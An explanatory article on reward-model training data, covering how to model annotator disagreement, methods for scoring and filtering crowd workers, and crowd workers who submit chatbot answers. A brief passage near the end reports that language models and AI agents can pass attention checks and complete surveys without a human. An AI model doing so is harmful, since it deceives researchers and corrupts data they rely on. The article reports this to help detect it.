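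A language model trained with such a reward model learns to favor one side of a dispute almost as firmly as it learns to avoid responses that everyone disliked. In the necklace example, it might learn to write 356 words for everyone.

### Predicting the distribution of ratings

Keeping every rating is not enough to prevent this. If a model outputs one number and learns by minimizing squared error, training it on the separate ratings 5, 5, 5 and 1 has the same effect as training it on their mean. For any prediction x, the average squared error is (x − 4)² + 3, which is lowest at the mean, 4. The 3 comes from the disagreement between ratings and doesn't depend on x, so the model can't learn from it. *Diverging Preferences* found that models with a single output were no better than chance at identifying strongly diverging pairs, even when trained on all the ratings separately.

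A model can instead predict how likely each score is. For the ratings 5, 5, 5 and 1, the training target is a 75 percent chance of a 5 and a 25 percent chance of a 1. For 4, 4, 4 and 4, it is a 100 percent chance of a 4. Both targets have a mean of 4, but the model is now trained to distinguish them. If a team deletes the 1 before training, the first target becomes a 100 percent chance of a 5, and this method can't recover the disagreement.

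*Diverging Preferences* tested two methods of this kind on HelpSteer2. One predicts a probability for each of the five scores. The other predicts a mean and a variance for each response, then calculates how many annotators should prefer each response slightly, strongly or not at all. The table compares them with a standard reward model. The last column shows how often a model would rank a random strongly diverging pair as more divisive than a random other pair, with 0.5 being chance:

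| Reward model | Accuracy at predicting preferences | Detection of strong divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on combined preferences | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Predicting a mean and variance did not reduce accuracy, while predicting all five probabilities lowered it by about two percentage points. Neither method detects disagreement well enough to rely on for a single pair. Both could still help a team decide which responses to send to more annotators, or which pairs to handle separately when training a language model.

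A normal distribution has a single peak, so for a reply rated 1-1-5-5 it would make 3 the most likely score, although nobody gave a 3. Separate probabilities for each score can represent the split, but the usual training method ignores the order of the scores, so it penalizes mistaking a 5 for a 4 as much as mistaking it for a 1.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that generates scores without assuming a shape for their distribution. The model starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a possible score. Repeating this many times produces a set of scores that can have any number of peaks. In a comparison with repeated human ratings, the sets had more peaks when the raters disagreed more. Across five benchmarks, the model matched or outperformed models with conventional outputs trained on the same data.

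A developer can average these scores or use a more cautious summary, such as a value near the low end. Ratings of 1-5-5-5 and 4-4-4-4 have the same average, but the cautious summary is higher for the second reply, which nobody disliked. The spread of the scores can be wide because people disagree or because the model was trained on few similar responses.

Weighting is a simpler option for teams that want a single score. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each training example's error by a weight that reflects how trustworthy the example is:

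total loss = Σ (weight of example × error on example)

A reply rated 1-5-5-5 could keep its label of 4.0 and count half as much as a unanimous one. This is milder than changing the label to 5.0, but if the weights depend on agreement between annotators, the model still learns less from the replies people disagree about. The paper also suggests weighting annotators by how consistent their own answers are, which would reduce the influence of someone who clicks at random without penalizing someone who consistently disagrees with everyone else.

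## Removing whole annotators and the loss of minority opinions

Many teams remove the annotators they distrust, along with everything those people rated. The MAD rule considers one reply at a time, but annotator removal uses a worker's whole record, so it can distinguish a habit from a single dissent. Any of these three invented workers could have given the Canada reply its 1:

| | Canada reply | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 | Reply 6 |
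|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the other workers | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Ben gives everything a 1. Carla is strict but ranks most replies as the others do. Ana nearly always agrees with the others, so she may have noticed something about this reply. Removing individual outlier ratings would delete the 1 that each of them gave it. Removing all of Ben's ratings loses nothing of value, but removing all of Ana's or Carla's would discard five useful ratings along with the dissenting one.

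Researchers call people like Ben spammers, because they answer without doing the task. They are hard to distinguish from people who do the task and often disagree with the majority, because most filters measure agreement with other workers, which can be low for both groups. The contractor that collected HelpSteer2, for example, removed people who consistently disagreed with others.

### Three ways to score an annotator

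**Average pairwise kappa** is the simplest method. For each worker, a researcher calculates Cohen's kappa with every other worker and averages the results. The workers with the lowest averages are candidates for removal. This method wouldn't work on the dialogue dataset because most pairs of workers shared no items.

Removing low-scoring annotators raises agreement whether or not they did poor work. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, add that the procedure has "no natural stopping point", because deleting the most extreme worker keeps improving agreement until only one worker is left.

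**MACE**, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is their alternative. It is a probability model that assumes answers arise in three steps:

1. Each item has one right answer, and every option is equally likely beforehand.
2. A worker does the task with probability θ, which measures that worker's trustworthiness, and then always gives the right answer.
3. Otherwise, the worker follows a personal habit, such as answering "safe" nine times out of ten, whatever the item.

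The probability that a worker gives a particular answer is therefore

θ × (1 if the answer is right, 0 if not) + (1 − θ) × (how often the habit produces that answer)

Only the workers' answers are known at the start. The program assigns random values to each worker's trustworthiness and habits, uses them to calculate which answers are probably right, and then re-estimates each worker's values from how well their answers match. Hovy and colleagues repeated these two steps 50 times from each of 100 random starts and kept the run that best fit the data.

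Suppose two workers say a reply is unsafe and three say it is safe. The first two have a trustworthiness of 0.9 and choose either answer equally often when they don't do the task. The other three have a trustworthiness of 0.1 and always answer "safe" when they don't do the task. If the reply is unsafe, the probability of these five answers is 0.95² × 0.9³, or 0.658. If it is safe, the probability is 0.05² × 1³, or 0.0025. MACE therefore gives a 99.6 percent probability that the reply is unsafe, even though most of the workers said it was safe.

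MACE relies on the strong assumption that careful workers give the same answer. It also ignores the order of a rating scale. If the estimated right answer is 5, a considered 4 counts against a worker as much as a careless 1, unless one rating fits the worker's habits better than the other.

**CrowdTruth** also scores items, on the principle that disagreement about an ambiguous item shouldn't count heavily against anyone. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, set out the current formulas. Every score starts at 1, and the program then recalculates the following until they stop changing:

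- **Item clarity:** the average agreement between pairs of workers on the item, with better workers counting more.
- **Agreement with individuals:** a worker's average agreement with each other worker, with clearer items and better workers counting more.
- **Agreement with the group:** how closely a worker's answers match the combined answers of everyone else, again with clearer items counting more.

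A worker's quality is the product of the two agreement scores. When workers choose one option per item, any two workers either agree completely or not at all, so ratings of 4 and 5 count as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. The full version also gives less weight to answer options that workers use inconsistently.

*Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) illustrates the weighting with 20 workers. If 19 choose label A and one chooses B, 171 of the 190 pairs of workers agree, so the item's clarity in the first round is 0.90. If the workers are split evenly among ten labels, only ten pairs agree, and the clarity is 0.05. The lone dissenter on the first item loses a lot of credit, while nobody loses much on the second. The weighting protects people who disagree about confusing items, but a person who is alone in objecting to something gets the largest penalty.

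### A test on known spammers

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested all three scores on data in which other researchers had identified the spammers. They considered 22 datasets but could use only two, mostly because the others didn't identify the spammers or no longer included their answers. HelpSteer2 was among those they excluded.

DICES-350 contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that 123 people in the United States rated every conversation and that the researchers flagged 19 of these raters for low-quality work. The other dataset comes from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), a survey of Mechanical Turk workers about their experiences. In it, 207 people answered 16 questions on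 a 7-point scale, and 40 of them were flagged.

Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by each score and removed them from the bottom up. A filter that removes nobody has an accuracy of 85 percent on DICES and 81 percent on the survey, because those are the shares of genuine annotators. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine annotator subtracts one, so a filter beats this baseline only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

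On the survey, none of the three scores met this condition, however many people the researchers removed. The scores could still have been better than chance, since even a score that picked spammers at twice the rate of a random draw would not meet it. On DICES, kappa and MACE beat the figure for removing nobody when they removed fewer than 10 percent of annotators. They did best at 2 to 4 percent, or about three to five people, although 19 had been flagged. CrowdTruth quickly fell below the figure for removing nobody.

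Fleisig and colleagues also compared each item's mean label after filtering with its mean among genuine annotators only. With a perfect filter, the two means would be equal. On the survey, the gap between them changed little until a filter had removed about 5 percent of people, and then it grew. On DICES, the gap grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other scores. They conclude that teams using these methods should remove fewer than 5 percent of annotators.

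Filtering generally made the remaining answers less varied too. One measure was entropy, which is zero when everyone gives an item the same answer and highest when answers are spread evenly. Entropy fell fastest with CrowdTruth, even though its inventors wanted to preserve disagreement. Removing people at random didn't have this effect, so the loss came from which people the filters removed.

This evidence comes from only two datasets, and both ask for opinions, where disagreement is normal. The survey also gives each filter only 16 answers per person. The spammer labels are uncertain too, because the researchers based them on evidence such as timing and failed checks and may have misjudged some people. The advice to stay below 5 percent is therefore a reasonable precaution for subjective ratings, but not a general rule.

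### Why always giving the same answer works

Most of the flagged annotators had answer patterns much like those of genuine ones. The few who stood out were less random than everyone else and gave nearly the same answer every time. In DICES, this is partly a result of the flagging criteria, because Aroyo and colleagues flagged people for giving every conversation the same label, as well as for finishing suspiciously fast.

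Fleisig and colleagues then simulated spammers who answered at random and spammers who always gave the most common answer in the dataset. Kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE were all good at detecting the random spammers. Only MACE detected the second type, and it did so on only one of the two datasets, DICES.

An invented example shows why. Workers judge 100 conversations. On 80 of them, three quarters of genuine workers answer "safe", and on the other 20, two fifths do. The table shows how well three kinds of worker agree with a genuine worker:

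| Worker | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Another genuine worker | 60% | 0.09 |
| Always answers "safe" | 68% | 0 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 0 |

The worker who always answers "safe" without reading the conversations agrees with genuine workers more often than they agree with one another. When most people rate an item "safe", answering "safe" gives the best chance of matching a randomly chosen worker. Genuine workers sometimes hold the minority view, which lowers their agreement with the others.

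Kappa corrects for this, but not by enough to be useful. A spammer who always gives the same answer gets a kappa of exactly 0, only slightly below a typical genuine worker's score on such a subjective task. Someone who reads every conversation and regularly reaches the opposite conclusion to the majority gets a negative kappa and ranks below the spammer.

Kappa may also have failed in the simulation because it is undefined for two workers who both give the same single answer to every item, and some software could count them as agreeing perfectly. In a pool of 123 workers with 19 such spammers, this would raise each spammer's average kappa with the other workers to about 0.15, above the averages of the genuine workers in the example.

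MACE can learn that a worker habitually answers "safe", so it found all the fixed spammers in DICES. On the survey, one answer was the most common for most questions, so MACE estimated that it was usually correct. This made workers who always chose it look perfectly competent.

### Tasks with right answers

These scores do better on the tasks they were designed for. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied the answers, so they could calculate how often each worker was right. They then correlated this with each score:

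| Task | Items | Workers | Average kappa | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 164 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| How two events relate in time | 462 | 76 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Which sense of a word is meant | 177 | 34 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The MACE figures are for a version that starts by assuming that most workers either try or don't, with few in between. Kappa did badly on word senses because nearly everyone correctly chose the same few answers, which left little agreement beyond chance.

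On such tasks, a worker who often disagrees with a well-supported answer is probably wrong, so removing or discounting that person does little harm. But the gain in accuracy can be small. MACE's answers were 93 percent correct on the first task, compared with 90 percent for a majority vote, and the two methods tied on word senses.

Ratings of model replies often mix questions that have a right answer, such as whether the sister in the Canada example can easily come to dinner on Sunday, with questions that don't, such as how warm a reply should sound. A team could use MACE for the first kind and keep dissenters' ratings for the second, but a single appropriateness score combines both.

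### Checks that don't depend on agreement

Fleisig and colleagues recommend judging annotators by evidence other than their ratings, such as how long they take, how often earlier employers accepted their work, and how they answer test items with known answers. An attention check, such as an instruction to choose a particular option, can catch annotators who aren't reading, without penalizing unusual opinions. Genuine workers sometimes fail these checks for innocent reasons, so a single failure is weak evidence.

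Test items should have undisputed answers, and those answers should vary. If 80 percent of the test items are safe, a worker who always answers "safe" passes 80 percent of them. Including a few plainly unsafe replies would quickly expose this worker.

Mistakes can also hurt the workers, because a rejected job can cost them their pay and damage the approval record that helps them get more work. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* found that workers consider some common quality controls ineffective and unfair.

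Another approach checks whether an annotator's answers are consistent with one another. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) gave a language model ten social media comments with one annotator's judgments of whether each was offensive, then had it predict the same annotator's judgments of other comments. If the model's F1 score was below 0.45, they removed the annotator as inconsistent. One removed annotator had marked "Can't wait to see you guys" as offensive and a crude sexual comment as inoffensive.

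People with unusual but steady opinions should be as predictable as anyone else, so this consistency test can avoid flagging them. On the larger of two datasets, CrowdTruth flagged 1,124 annotators, and 666 of them passed the test. The test also flagged 841 annotators whom CrowdTruth would have kept, so the two methods measure different things.

It's less clear that the consistency test chooses better. Dutta and colleagues judged both methods by how well a language model could predict the combined labels of Democrats, Republicans and Independents after filtering. Their method scored higher for all three groups on both datasets, with F1 of 0.67 to 0.70 against 0.64 to 0.67 on the larger one. But they used the same model to select annotators and to predict the labels. Removing annotators whose labels a model predicts badly should make the remaining labels easier to predict, much as deleting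 disagreement raises alpha.

The threshold also removed about 30 percent of annotators from one dataset and 45 percent from the other, far more than 5 percent. In the larger dataset, where people rated comments in sets of 20, each score could be based on only ten predictions. The language model may predict some groups' opinions less accurately than others', and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that such biases could affect the results. Someone who marks everything as offensive is perfectly predictable, so a team still needs test items to catch people who give the same answer every time.

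### Workers who answer with a language model

Crowd workers can now paste a task into a chatbot and submit its answer. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in July and August 2025. Participants were suspected of using AI if they copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8 percent of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98 percent.

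Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had seen answers they believed came from AI. The most common purpose of these studies was to evaluate model outputs.

The usual checks don't reliably catch AI use. Of the 44 researchers, 28 had treated unusually fast completion as a sign of it. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of ten minutes against six, though the difference was not statistically significant. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) describes how language models can pass ordinary attention checks and how AI agents can complete a whole survey without a human. Newer checks may work for a while. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a March 2026 experiment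 in which 98 percent of Prolific respondents passed a video-based check, but only 17 percent of AI agents did.

Most of this evidence concerns written answers, and people may treat ratings differently. In Xu and Malkin's study, 67 percent of the suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91 percent of the others. Leading chatbots all got it right when the researchers tried them, so some participants probably used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves. If so, their ratings would be careless, and agreement would fall.

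If workers do copy their ratings from a chatbot, agreement is likely to rise. Suppose four workers rate each reply, with an interval alpha of 0.43, and some of them submit the same chatbot's rating instead of their own. The chatbot is exactly as accurate as one worker and uses the scale in the same way, but everyone who asks it gets the same mistakes:

| Share of workers who copy | Alpha | Correlation of the label with appropriateness |
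|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 8% | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 84% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.66 |

At the share of suspected AI users that Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, alpha would exceed 0.8 without anyone deleting a rating. But the labels would be worse, because averaging can't cancel a mistake that most workers share.

Real chatbots vary their answers, and workers use different ones, so the rise would probably be smaller. The labels could also improve if the chatbot were good enough. In this example, its ratings would need a correlation with appropriateness above 0.87 to beat the mean of four honest workers. That is plausible, since in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* language models agreed with careful readers more than crowd workers did. But a team that wanted a chatbot's opinion could get it without paying a crowd, and the labels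 would still be missing people's own opinions.

Copying also reverses the effect of an agreement filter. In the example, workers who copy agree perfectly with one another, while honest workers agree only partly with anyone. Once a few workers copy, they rank above the honest workers on agreement, so the filter removes the honest workers first.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, found signs of this in real ratings. They used 10,461 comparisons in which people rated their preference between two model responses on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-4's answers shared more information with a human rater's than two experts' answers did with each other.

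Their remedy is to collect AI answers to the same questions and look for agreement that these can't explain. They group the questions by the AI's answer. Within each group, a worker's score is

how often the worker matches a colleague on the same question − how often their answers match on different questions

Two people who read the responses should agree more often on the same question than on different ones. If they merely copy the AI, they give similar answers throughout a group, so the two rates of agreement roughly cancel.

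To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced some workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or usually gave the most common answer. They measured how often each method ranked a genuine worker above a cheat, where 0.5 is chance. On the preference data, the new score averaged 0.85, against 0.65 for plain agreement and 0.68 for a well-known predecessor of MACE. In the worst tenth of cases, both older methods fell to about 0.4, so they ranked cheats above genuine workers more often than not.

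The method works best when the team's AI resembles the one the workers used, but the team can only guess which one that was. An honest worker whose opinions happen to match the AI's can also score as badly as someone who copied its answers, because the worker adds little that those answers don't already contain.
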